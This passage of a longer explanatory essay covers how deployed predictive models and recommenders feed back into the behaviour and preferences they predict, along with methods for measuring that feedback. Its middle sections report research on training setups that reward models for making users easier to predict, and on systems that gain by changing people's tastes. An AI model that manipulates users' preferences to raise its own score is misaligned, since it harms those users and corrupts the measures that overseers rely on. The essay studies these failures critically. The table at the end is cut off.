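Better predictions can also leave people worse off because of how other companies react. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies several companies that offer predictions to the same users. Each user picks a company whose prediction is right for her, and each company tries to attract as many users as it can.

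Suppose three companies must answer a yes-or-no question for a group of users who look identical in the data. The right answer is yes for 60% of them and no for 40%. If all three companies answer yes, each gets a third of the users. One of them can do better by answering no, since it then wins the whole 40%. Every user then finds a company that gives the right answer for her.

Now suppose that better data narrow the groups, so that in a typical group the answer is yes for 70% of users and no for 30%. A company that switched to no would win only 30% of users, less than the third it gets when all three companies answer yes, so all three answer yes. The better data have lowered each company's best possible error from 40% to 30%, but raised the share of users who get a wrong prediction from zero to 30%. In general, all companies give the same answer once the minority share falls below one divided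 by the number of companies.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with image-recognition models that ranged from AlexNet to ResNet50. Their argument depends on users being able to tell which company is right for them, which someone selling a house once in a decade usually can't do. It doesn't depend on those particular models, which are now old. They measure welfare as the share of users who get a correct prediction, without prices or payments. The result therefore shows only that accuracy for one company can differ from accuracy for users, and doesn't establish a loss of surplus.

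*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), which focuses on payments, simulates two sellers of subscription contracts and one buyer. The buyer is an AI agent run on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. Each seller chooses one of three monthly markups and one of three ways to word its fees. All three wordings disclose every term, but some are harder to understand. The agent then picks a contract or declines both.

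Ning compared two kinds of help. With the calculator, the agent turned each contract into a sum, and ordinary software did the arithmetic and chose the better deal. With disclosure, the agent received the correct total price of each contract and chose for itself. Ning tested every combination of markups and wordings in 48 scenarios, then looked for combinations in which neither seller could profit by changing its own choice, and used those that were worst for the buyer.

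| | Calculator | Disclosed totals |
|---|---|---|
| **Best choice made** | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| **Consumer surplus, all offers equally common** | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| **Consumer surplus after sellers adapt** | 32.92 | 53.06 |
| **Seller profit after sellers adapt** | 49.43 | 34.92 |
| **Total surplus after sellers adapt** | 82.34 | 87.98 |

The calculator was better than disclosure on a fixed set of offers, but once sellers chose their offers to suit the agent, disclosure gave consumers 20.14 units more. This happened because the agent sometimes left charges out of its sums when it used the calculator. In one scenario it calculated totals of 129 and 162 for contracts that cost 166.8 and 288, and it chose the worse deal. When two sellers both had a medium markup and moderately complicated wording, and one cut its markup to zero, that seller's average profit fell from 28.23 to 20.40. When the agent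 saw the correct totals and the seller used plain wording, the same cut raised its profit from 31.87 to 34.20.

Most of the consumers' gain was a transfer from sellers, who earned 14.51 less. Total surplus rose by 5.64. Only the 5.64 corresponds to Malik and Manzoor's claim, and it leaves out the cost of checking the totals, which Ning did not model.

The ranking is also uncertain. When Ning re-solved the sellers' problem for each new draw of scenarios, the difference in consumer surplus ranged from −13.32 to 33.77. With the sellers' strategies held fixed and tested on 16 new scenarios, the advantage of disclosure was 25.51, with an interval from 10.69 to 42.08. A more capable agent would probably misread fewer contracts. Ning proves that sellers never gain from complicated wording when the buyer always calculates correctly, so this loss should shrink as agents improve.

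The size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Ning gives the example of a buyer choosing among options worth 100, 99 and 0. A buyer who picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets 90 on average, while one who picks the best option only 80% of the time but otherwise picks the one worth 99 gets 99.8.

### Training a model for welfare

If accuracy is a poor guide to surplus, operators could train their models on surplus directly. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, argue for this whenever predictions affect who gets something scarce. Their example is a school that uses past records to predict which students extra teaching would help to pass a final exam. Even an accurate model can allocate the places badly, because some of the chosen students may turn the offer down and the model does not account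 for how much passing would be worth to each student.

They propose to keep accurate prediction as a tool but to judge the whole system by:

welfare = average of (weight × gain)

The gain is what a person gets from the rule that turns predictions into decisions, and the weight is how much that person's gain should count. The framework starts with accuracy alone, then adds the decisions an organisation makes with the predictions, and finally adds the choices people make in response. A property website would need the last stage, since it affects buyers and sellers only through what they do with its estimates.

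The distinction between transfers and losses depends on the weights chosen for buyers and sellers. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that equal weights are also a value judgement, although they look neutral. If a first-time buyer overpays by 5, welfare is unchanged when both sides count equally, but it falls by 5 if a government decides that gains to first-time buyers should count double.

Measuring the gains is harder because sales with very different surpluses can leave the same record. When a home sells for 104, the buyer might have valued it at 108 and the seller at 100, for a surplus of 8, or they might have valued it at 150 and 60, for a surplus of 90. The operators could ask people for their valuations, but a buyer who expects the answer to influence the next estimate has a reason to understate, and a seller has a reason to overstate. Rosenfeld and Xu accept that a planner would have to draw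 out people's preferences, give them reasons to answer truthfully and predict how they would respond to each policy.

A website could track outcomes that prediction error leaves out, such as how long homes stay on the market and how many listings expire without a sale. Neither measures surplus directly. A listing may expire because an inflated estimate led the owner to ask too much, or because nobody who viewed the home valued it as much as the owner did.

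## When the model changes the preferences themselves

Every calculation of surplus so far has assumed that people's tastes are fixed. In the housing model, published estimates change what buyers pay but not what they want, so the true value, v, remains a fixed standard whatever the website does. This assumption is hard to defend for recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or articles that each user sees. Someone whose feed shows mostly news for a year may come to like news more, and the company then trains its next model on her clicks.

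Suppose a user clicks on news and music equally often when she joins a site, and a year later 90% of her clicks are on news. Without the site, news would have risen to 60% of her clicks, because there was an election that year. The intrinsic shift is then 10 percentage points and the induced shift is 30. This is the counterfactual split used earlier for prices, now applied to preferences. A home buyer could at least try to say what a house is worth to her apart from the website's figure. This user's present tastes already include the induced shift, so she can't report what she would have come to prefer without the site, however honestly she answers.

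### Making users easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early account of why a recommender might change its users. They call an induced shift "auto-induced distributional shift". They point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting its existing users better or by making them easier to predict. The user in the example became easier to predict, since always guessing "news" would have been right half the time when they joined and is right 90% of the time a year later.

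Whether a model learns to exploit the second route depends on how its developers train it. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which training methods reward doing so. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number every round eliminates the error on the first number from the next round on, and the total falls to about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

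The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a model plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The developers tell the model to maximize only its score in the current round, so it passes if it defects.

Ordinary training methods passed both tests because they adjust a model only on its immediate results. Population-based training often failed. It trains many models at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to the training settings. A model that happened to sacrifice accuracy in one round had better results later, when the selection took place, so its behavior spread. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. Q-learning, another standard method, failed the second test in three of five runs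 even without this selection. A model that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation appears to be rewarded immediately.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that one model's sacrifice benefited another. This nearly eliminated the failures in both tests, but it didn't work on their simulated news site. There, showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in models that were more than about 60% accurate.

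The simulation assumes that recommendations change tastes, so it provides no evidence that they do. But it shows that a company could unintentionally reward models for changing tastes. A firm that runs several recommenders side by side and keeps the one with the best long-run figures also selects among models, although Krueger and colleagues did not test a commercial system.

### When accuracy changes who stays

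Accuracy can also rise because users who are hard to predict leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) isolates this effect by assuming that each group's tastes never change. Only the groups' shares of the population change, with better-served groups growing and worse-served ones shrinking.

Suppose a site predicts correctly for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and each group makes up half of its users. Overall accuracy is 75%. If dissatisfied members of B leave until B makes up only a fifth of users, accuracy rises to 84%, and if all of B leaves, it reaches 90%. The increase comes entirely from the change in who uses the site, with the model and each person's preferences staying the same. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the operators never retrain the model, overall accuracy cannot fall, and the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually takes over.

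A retrained model gives most weight to the largest group, so retraining may not help the groups that the model serves badly. With unlimited data and computing power, one group usually still takes over. Groups can coexist in theory, but a small disturbance starts a shift towards one of them. However, ordinary imperfections such as limited data can make coexistence stable.

When several groups survive in equilibrium, they must all receive equally accurate predictions, since otherwise their shares would still be changing. An auditor who compared accuracy across the remaining groups would find the system fair. Saig and Rosenfeld ask whether some systems look fair because they have already driven other groups out.

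People who leave in this way lose only the difference between what the service was first worth to them and what their best alternative is worth. Suppose the service was worth 8 to each member of B, retraining for A reduced this to 6, and the best alternative is worth 7. Members of B leave and each end up 1 worse off than at first, not 8. The site's records no longer include them, so its average satisfaction may rise despite their loss. Housing differs because people who stop consulting a property website still sell their homes. Those sale prices remain in public records, and the website has less influence on them.

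### Estimating the tastes people would have had

To measure an induced change in tastes, one needs an estimate of the natural change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, define natural change ideally as what would happen to a user who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random. The method has four steps:

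1. Collect records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's changing tastes from these records. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, for example that people choose an item more often the more they like it.
3. Use the model to simulate how the same people's tastes would change under a new recommender and under the random one.
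4. Score the new recommender's items by the tastes people would have under each.

Nobody can observe real people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users gradually adopted tastes that were easier for the recommender to satisfy, and their choices were more predictable for some tastes than for others. The table compares three recommenders. The short-sighted one maximises immediate engagement, the long-term one maximises total engagement, and the third also receives credit for items that suit users' initial and natural tastes.

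| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with added credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| **Initial** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| **Natural** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but worst, with a negative score, when judged by their initial or natural tastes. The third recommender was trained partly to score well on initial and natural tastes, so its good scores there are not very surprising. Its engagement is about 30% lower than the long-term recommender's, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

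These scores use the simulated users' real tastes. When Carroll and colleagues estimated tastes from behaviour instead, as a company would have to, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly by their combined scores. But it gave the long-term recommender 2.05 on natural tastes when the correct figure was −1.09. A company using these estimates could have identified the worse recommender, but would not have learned that users with their natural tastes would have disliked its recommendations.

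The random baseline is also questionable. In the simulation, users' tastes drifted under random recommendations too, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A random feed is also a way of choosing what people see. Housing markets existed for centuries without published estimates, but a site with billions of videos can't operate without some way of choosing which ones to show.

### Separating a choice from a recommendation

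Researchers have been better able to measure what deployed recommenders show than how tastes change. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to compare what people watched with what YouTube would have led them to watch. They selected 125 users from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022, and deliberately included many who watched a lot of far-right content.

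For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Repeated runs produced 1,304 viewing histories of 120 videos each.

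The difference in partisanship between the first bot and each of the others reflects the user's own choices. On a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08, the baseline differences were 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. All three are positive, so people chose more partisan videos than the recommender offered. The difference was larger for heavier viewers of far-right content. Thirty more far-right videos in the first half of the history increased the difference for the top sidebar video by about 0.09, which is more than a standard deviation.

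In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 of these views. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 views.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. Their experiment shows whether the recommender was pushing people towards partisan videos at the time, but not where the preferences came from, because bots have no tastes to change and the real users had been on YouTube for years. If earlier recommendations gave someone a liking for far-right videos, the researchers would count that liking as her own. This is like treating last year's house sale prices as true values when the website had already influenced them. The results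 also apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) make a similar division for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using the choices of two million American users. They compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix recommends to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Existing differences in taste accounted for 51.3% of the gap, and the effect of showing a title to anyone accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% came from showing titles to people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. They estimate that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%.

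Zielnicki and colleagues' model infers a user's tastes from everything she has watched, including titles that Netflix recommended. A person who discovered crime dramas through a recommendation would therefore count, a year later, as someone who simply likes crime dramas. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users.

### Experiments that look for changed minds

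Researchers come closer to measuring induced preferences when they change what people see and then ask about their opinions. They have studied political attitudes most closely, though these aren't the same as tastes in entertainment.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw a balanced set of recommendations, while others saw three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that opposed it. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes, so a change in clicks is not enough to show a change in preferences. Sessions lasted only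 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer exposure.

A longer experiment on the social network X did find changes in attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the site's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

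Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so it continues to influence them after it is switched off. If so, a company can't discover its users' natural preferences by turning the recommender off. Part of the asymmetry could also come from differences between the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, about a quarter of the sample, and the rest.

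*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment with five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. Together with the results from X, these findings make it hard to argue that feeds only reflect opinions people already hold.

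Behaviour can also change for a long time because the recommender has learned something, even if the user hasn't changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform that wanted to encourage users to sleep. For a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities recommended sleep. Each treated user could receive at most one boosted video. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

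Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed more celebrity content. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the feed matched them better. The data would look much the same, though, if the campaign had given users a new taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues argue against that explanation using differences between types of content and types of user, but they did not observe tastes directly.

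### Which tastes should count

Even a perfect estimate of the induced change would not settle whether it did any harm. Suppose the user who moved from music to news looks at ten items a day and likes some variety. Let s be her taste for news, between 0 and 1, and let the value of a day's viewing be:

value = (number of news items)^s × (number of music items)^(1 − s)

Someone with this value function who chooses freely will pick 10 × s news items. When the user joined, s was 0.5, so she chose five of each. Without the site, s would have risen to 0.6 and she would now choose six news items. With the site, s is 0.9 and she chooses nine.

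| Tastes used as the standard | Without the site: 6 news, 4 music | With the site: 9 news, 1 music |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial (s = 0.5)** | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| **Natural (s = 0.6)** | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| **Current (s = 0.9)** | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The site has made her worse off judged by her initial and natural tastes, and better off judged by her current ones. Figures in different rows can't be compared, because her choices don't show whether a satisfied news enthusiast is happier than a satisfied music lover. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine eight ways to handle such conflicts and find a serious fault in each. Most of these are variations on four answers.

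If designers score a system only by how well it serves users' initial preferences, it seems to gain nothing by changing those preferences. Tom Everitt and colleagues have proposed AI agent designs of this kind. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) studies users who apply a similar standard, ignoring some recommendations to keep their innate preferences from drifting. The main objection is that people have good reasons to change their minds, and this standard would hold them to their old tastes. It also leaves the system with an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

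People often understand an experience better once they have had it, which is a reason to judge a choice by their later preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, asks whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the problem that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that when preferences depend on the nudge, the test may not pick out a single best option. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase, and that their case would be less persuasive if they kept to one.

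A company that can change people's preferences has an advantage if their satisfaction is judged by the preferences they hold at each moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points but makes him a believer, and each one after that adds 100. A system that maximizes the total will convert him if it plans for more than two rounds.

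Economists met the same difficulty in advertising. Dixit and Norman, in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising in a wide range of cases, even when judged by the tastes people have after seeing it. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that their analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it leaves out the gain when advertising moves goods to people who now value them more, as it may do. This objection would matter for houses, since only one family can live in each, but it seems weaker for online videos, since one person's viewing doesn't prevent another's.

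**Preferences without the system.** This standard gives the company no credit for tastes it created but allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues used it in 2022, and it corresponds most closely to v in the housing model. It is hard to measure, and it treats all influence as suspect, even though a language course or a therapy app may exist to change what people want. If someone learned to love opera from a recommender, their pleasure would not count. Natural change can also be bad for people, for instance if a lonely user would have become more withdrawn without the site.

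**Considered judgement.** One could instead ask what the user would want if she were well informed and had thought carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" takes this approach to AI, and other researchers have tried to correct recorded choices for known biases. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which examined the feeds of 715 American users, gives some reason to look beyond clicks, because it treats engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful thought, and that person's own values will affect the answer. If people partly form their preferences by choosing, there may also be no single considered preference to find.

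As a cautious alternative, Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing a system to influence people only if the result is better than having no system, judged by every set of tastes they could end up with. In the example, steering the user to nine news items fails this test. A recommender that kept her at six news items and four music items, but found ones she enjoyed more, would pass. The weakness is that when tastes conflict sharply, as Bob's do, the only acceptable system may be one that does nothing.

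Malik and Manzoor's claim about lost surplus does not automatically apply to recommenders, because a recommender can change people's tastes. People may end up choosing exactly what they now like, in which case there is no loss by their current preferences. Anyone who claims that feedback has destroyed surplus must then specify whether they measure the loss by people's current preferences or by the preferences those people would have had without the recommender.

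## Measuring the feedback and correcting for it

To measure how much a model influences people, researchers have to observe what people do when its output changes for a reason unrelated to what they want. Ordinary sales records rarely show this, because a property website gives its highest estimates to the homes that buyers already like best. Researchers therefore vary the output on purpose or look for cases where it varied by accident. For a property website, the main quantity to measure is reliance, α. Operators who know α can calculate the true error of their estimates from the measured error.

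### Hiding some of the estimates

The most direct experiment is to hide the estimates for randomly chosen homes. The operators still calculate an estimate for each hidden home and compare it with the sale price afterwards. Since buyers and sellers never saw the figure, it cannot have pulled the price towards itself. In the housing model, reliance multiplies the typical gap between estimate and price by 1 − α, so:

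α = 1 − (typical error for visible estimates / typical error for hidden estimates)

If the errors are typically $20,000 for hidden estimates and $10,000 for visible ones, α is 0.5. Comparing average prices wouldn't reveal α, because publishing estimates doesn't change the average price when they are too high as often as too low.

Malik and Manzoor point out that buyers and sellers in this experiment may not believe that an estimate is missing at random. If buyers suspect that the owner had a low estimate removed, they will offer less, and the experiment will measure their suspicion as well as their reliance on estimates.

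Buyers and sellers of hidden homes may also look up the estimates for similar homes nearby. Suppose reliance on visible estimates is 0.5, and these buyers and sellers give a weight of 0.2 to a neighbour's estimate that contains the same error. The typical error for hidden homes is then $16,000 instead of $20,000, and the formula gives a reliance of about 0.38. Hiding every estimate in some randomly chosen towns would reduce this leakage, but the operators would have far fewer independent units to compare.

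The leakage is one example of a wider problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that when one person's prediction can affect other people's outcomes, changing a single prediction doesn't have the same effect as deploying a new model for everyone. An experiment on scattered homes can therefore miss part of a website's effect on a whole market.

### Adding small errors

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that keeps every prediction visible. The method is meant for large systems in which many models feed into one another, so that nobody can list all the routes by which a model's output might return to it. In the paper's example, a search engine predicts which results are news and features them. More people click on the featured results, and the extra clicks make those results look even more like news the next time.

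The operators add a small random number to each prediction before they publish it, then check whether the next predictions follow the added noise. Because the noise is random, it has no connection with trends, tastes or anything else that might change the next prediction. If the feedback is linear, the estimator is:

feedback = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

A result of 0.3 means that raising today's prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.3.

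The standard error of this estimate is the standard deviation of the next predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. Small noise therefore requires a lot of data. If a website adds noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 to estimates whose standard deviation across homes is $100,000, it would need 160,000 homes for a standard error of 0.05. Wager and colleagues reduce this number by first subtracting from each next prediction the value they would expect given the current one. If what remains has a standard deviation of $20,000, the website needs only 6,400 homes.

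The method assumes that feedback adds to what the model would have predicted without it. It can trace feedback that follows a curve or jumps, but it can't establish the overall level, because it compares slightly different published predictions with one another and doesn't compare them with publishing no prediction. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary. Their pilot study used records from a working search-engine classifier, but they added the feedback themselves, so the study tested the method without measuring the classifier's actual feedback.

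In housing, the method could easily miss the feedback. Under Malik and Manzoor's averaging rule, a home's next estimate might be the average of 25 sale prices. If every home gets its own noise and reliance is 0.5, an extra $5,000 on one estimate raises that home's price by $2,500 but raises the next estimate by only $100. The estimator would give 0.02, although an error shared by the whole cluster would return at half its size. The operators could avoid this by adding the same noise to every home in a cluster, or they could measure reliance directly from sale prices:

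α = Cov(sale price, noise) / Var(noise)

Malik and Manzoor doubt that a property website could run such experiments regularly. Shopping sites and search engines often do, but a property website may face too much scrutiny. At a reliance of 0.15, lowering an estimate by $5,000 would cost the seller about $750 and save the buyer the same amount. The sum is small relative to the price of a house, but the seller would have good reason to object if she found out.

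In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) vary whole models instead of single predictions. The operators deploy several models and record the share of people who choose each action from a fixed list. In the paper's main example, an employer changes its hiring threshold and observes how many workers acquire a skill. The method would work better for an owner's decision whether to list a home than for prices, which can take any value.

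### Using algorithm updates

Companies also change their estimates for reasons of their own. When a website revises its algorithm and recalculates old estimates, some of the estimates displayed when homes went on the market now look too high or too low. Malik and Manzoor compared sale prices between these two groups of homes, after matching them on their revised estimates and features. If one group's displayed estimates were 10% higher than the other's, and its homes sold for 1.5% more, reliance would be 0.15.

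This comparison works only if the update is unrelated to anything that local buyers and sellers know but the researchers can't observe. Malik and Manzoor make two assumptions to ensure this, one of which is that the algorithm uses no features hidden from the website's public pages. Suppose the old algorithm had private records of which homes have a sea view, and the new one doesn't. Homes with a view would have had displayed estimates above their revised ones, and they would also have sold for more because of the view. The comparison would wrongly attribute those higher prices to the displayed estimates and so overstate reliance.

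They also assume that there is no data leakage into the revised estimates. Leakage from the sale prices would bias the result the other way. A home that sold for a surprisingly high price would get a higher revised estimate, so its displayed estimate would look too low and reliance would appear weaker than it was. Malik and Manzoor find both assumptions plausible from Zillow's general descriptions, but outsiders can't check either one because Zillow doesn't disclose the algorithm.

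### Predicting from recorded predictions

An analyst who can't run an experiment might train a second model to predict a home's sale price from its features and the published estimate. She can then enter a different estimate for the same home and see how the predicted price changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions".

The approach fails when the website calculates a continuous estimate from the same features by a fixed rule, as in the earlier example of flats priced by the square metre. The second model can then attribute the price to the features, to the estimate or to any mixture of the two.

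Mendler-Dünner and colleagues demonstrated the danger by adding a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes to American census records. The second model attributed the outcome entirely to the published prediction, giving it a weight of 1 + α when the correct weight was α. When they replaced the published model with a new one, the second model made larger errors than a model that ignored published predictions.

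Randomness in the predictions solves the problem because it gives identical homes different estimates. In the experiments, even a small amount of noise was enough. The noise can also be accidental. If a typing error adds ten square metres to a flat's record, the website's estimate rises, but buyers who visit see the flat's real size. An analyst can use such errors if she knows how common and how large they tend to be.

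Without randomness, she can sometimes rely on the published model being more complicated than people's tastes, as in the earlier example of curved estimates and straight-line preferences. But she has to know enough about those tastes to be sure the curve comes from the website.

Predictions that move in steps also help measure reliance. Suppose a website rounds its estimates to the nearest $10,000. Two homes with unrounded estimates of $494,900 and $495,100 are practically equivalent, but the website shows $490,000 for one and $500,000 for the other. If homes just above the $495,000 cut-off sell for $1,500 more than homes just below it, reliance is $1,500 divided by $10,000, or 0.15. This comparison assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. To apply the result to homes far from any cut-off, the analyst must also assume that the estimate's effect on price does not depend on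 the home's features.

In each of these three conditions, with 200,000 training records, the second model predicted outcomes under a new published model as well as if it had trained on data from that model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still advise using the method for small changes to a model, because predictions about larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

The method also needs a record of the predictions people saw. Zillow updates its estimates several times a week, so an analyst would need the estimate shown when the buyer and seller agreed on a price. The method assumes that predictions leave the features unchanged, which is doubtful for Zillow because it uses list prices as an input.

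### Detecting drift that the model causes

The checkerboard detector of Gower-Winter and colleagues answers a narrower question: whether predictions are changing which cases arrive. A lender might use it to find out whether approving certain applicants attracts more people like them. The detector works in three stages:

1. The operators divide the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. They give neighbouring bands opposite predictions, such as "will repay" and "will default", whatever their usual model would predict. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, they swap the predictions.
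2. For each trial, they compare the first cases with the last and calculate how much more or less common each class became. They keep the changes for correctly predicted cases separate from those for incorrectly predicted ones.
3. They run a statistical test on the two sets of changes. If the sets differ, the detector reports that the predictions caused drift.

Swapping the predictions separates the two causes. If high earners are becoming more common for outside reasons, their numbers grow in every trial, but if favourable predictions attract them, the growth occurs mainly in the trials that give them those predictions.

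Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with a trial length of 1,000. Sudden intrinsic shifts seldom triggered false alarms, but they moderately reduced the detector's sensitivity to drift induced by the predictions. The loss was much larger when the shifts came more than once per trial. Gradual intrinsic drift did not noticeably weaken the detector, even when the drift changed direction often. But Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that this result is "perhaps overly optimistic". If a group of cases drifts from one band into the next before a trial ends, the detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real effect.

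Across the experiments, up to 20% of runs without induced drift produced a false alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, although they set the threshold for the statistical test at 1%.

They also tried two standard detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the features, detected drift induced by the deployed model at all but the weakest level, and more reliably than the checkerboard. But it can't distinguish induced drift from intrinsic drift. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error increases, detected none, because the feedback in these experiments could reduce the error. A property website that waited for its measured error to rise would miss the feedback for the same reason.

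The checkerboard requires operators to make deliberately wrong predictions about some people, and it has to run before the feedback settles, because a stable population has no drift left to detect. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known induced drift, so they added the drift themselves, even in their tests on existing datasets. On a property website, the checkerboard might show that high estimates bring certain homes onto the market, but it can't measure how far estimates move prices, because it only counts cases.

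### Accuracy before and after people act

Schmitt proposes the name "algometrics" for the study of time series that depend partly on the algorithms forecasting them. In this framework, historical risk is a model's expected error when nobody acts on its forecasts, and deployment risk is its expected error when people do. Deployment risk depends on how many people or how much money follows the model. The feedback gap is deployment risk minus historical risk.

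The simplest version of the theory is:

outcome = part predictable from history + β × action + noise

If nobody acted on the forecasts in the historical data, the action is always zero and every value of β fits equally well. Schmitt shows that β can be measured once actions vary for reasons unrelated to the noise. For example, a trading firm could randomise the timing of small parts of an order, or introduce a model in some markets before others. The possible error in the estimated deployment risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and is also smaller when the actions vary more independently of the other inputs.

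This result assumes that effects are linear. In real markets, the effect of an order on the price grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. A firm that assumed linear effects would therefore overestimate the impact of large orders if it experimented with small ones. Something similar could happen in housing if people accept a slightly wrong estimate but ignore an absurd one.

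Schmitt proves that the feedback gap cannot be large if the model's actions are small or outcomes barely respond to them. So when deciding whether a model needs an experiment or can safely be judged on historical data, the amount of money it moves may matter more than its complexity.

For a property website, historical risk corresponds to the measured error when estimates are hidden, and deployment risk to the measured error when they are visible. People's reliance on the estimates lowers deployment risk, so the feedback gap is negative, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in the model.

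### Correcting the reported error

Once the operators have an estimate of α, they can rearrange the equation for measured error:

true error variance = measured error variance / (1 − α)² − δσ_e²

The division reverses the effect of reliance. The subtraction removes the noise in sale prices, which would be there even if every estimate were perfect.

Suppose the measured error variance is 4σ_e² and reliance is 0.5. Dividing 4 by 0.25 gives 16, and subtracting a δ of 1/6 leaves a true error variance of about 15.8σ_e². If people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, the website would report a typical error of $20,000 when the true figure is $39,800. In Schmitt's terms, historical risk is 16σ_e², deployment risk is 4σ_e² and the feedback gap is −12σ_e².

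The correction is very sensitive to reliance. The table keeps the measured error at $20,000 and varies α.

| Reliance | True error variance | Typical true error |
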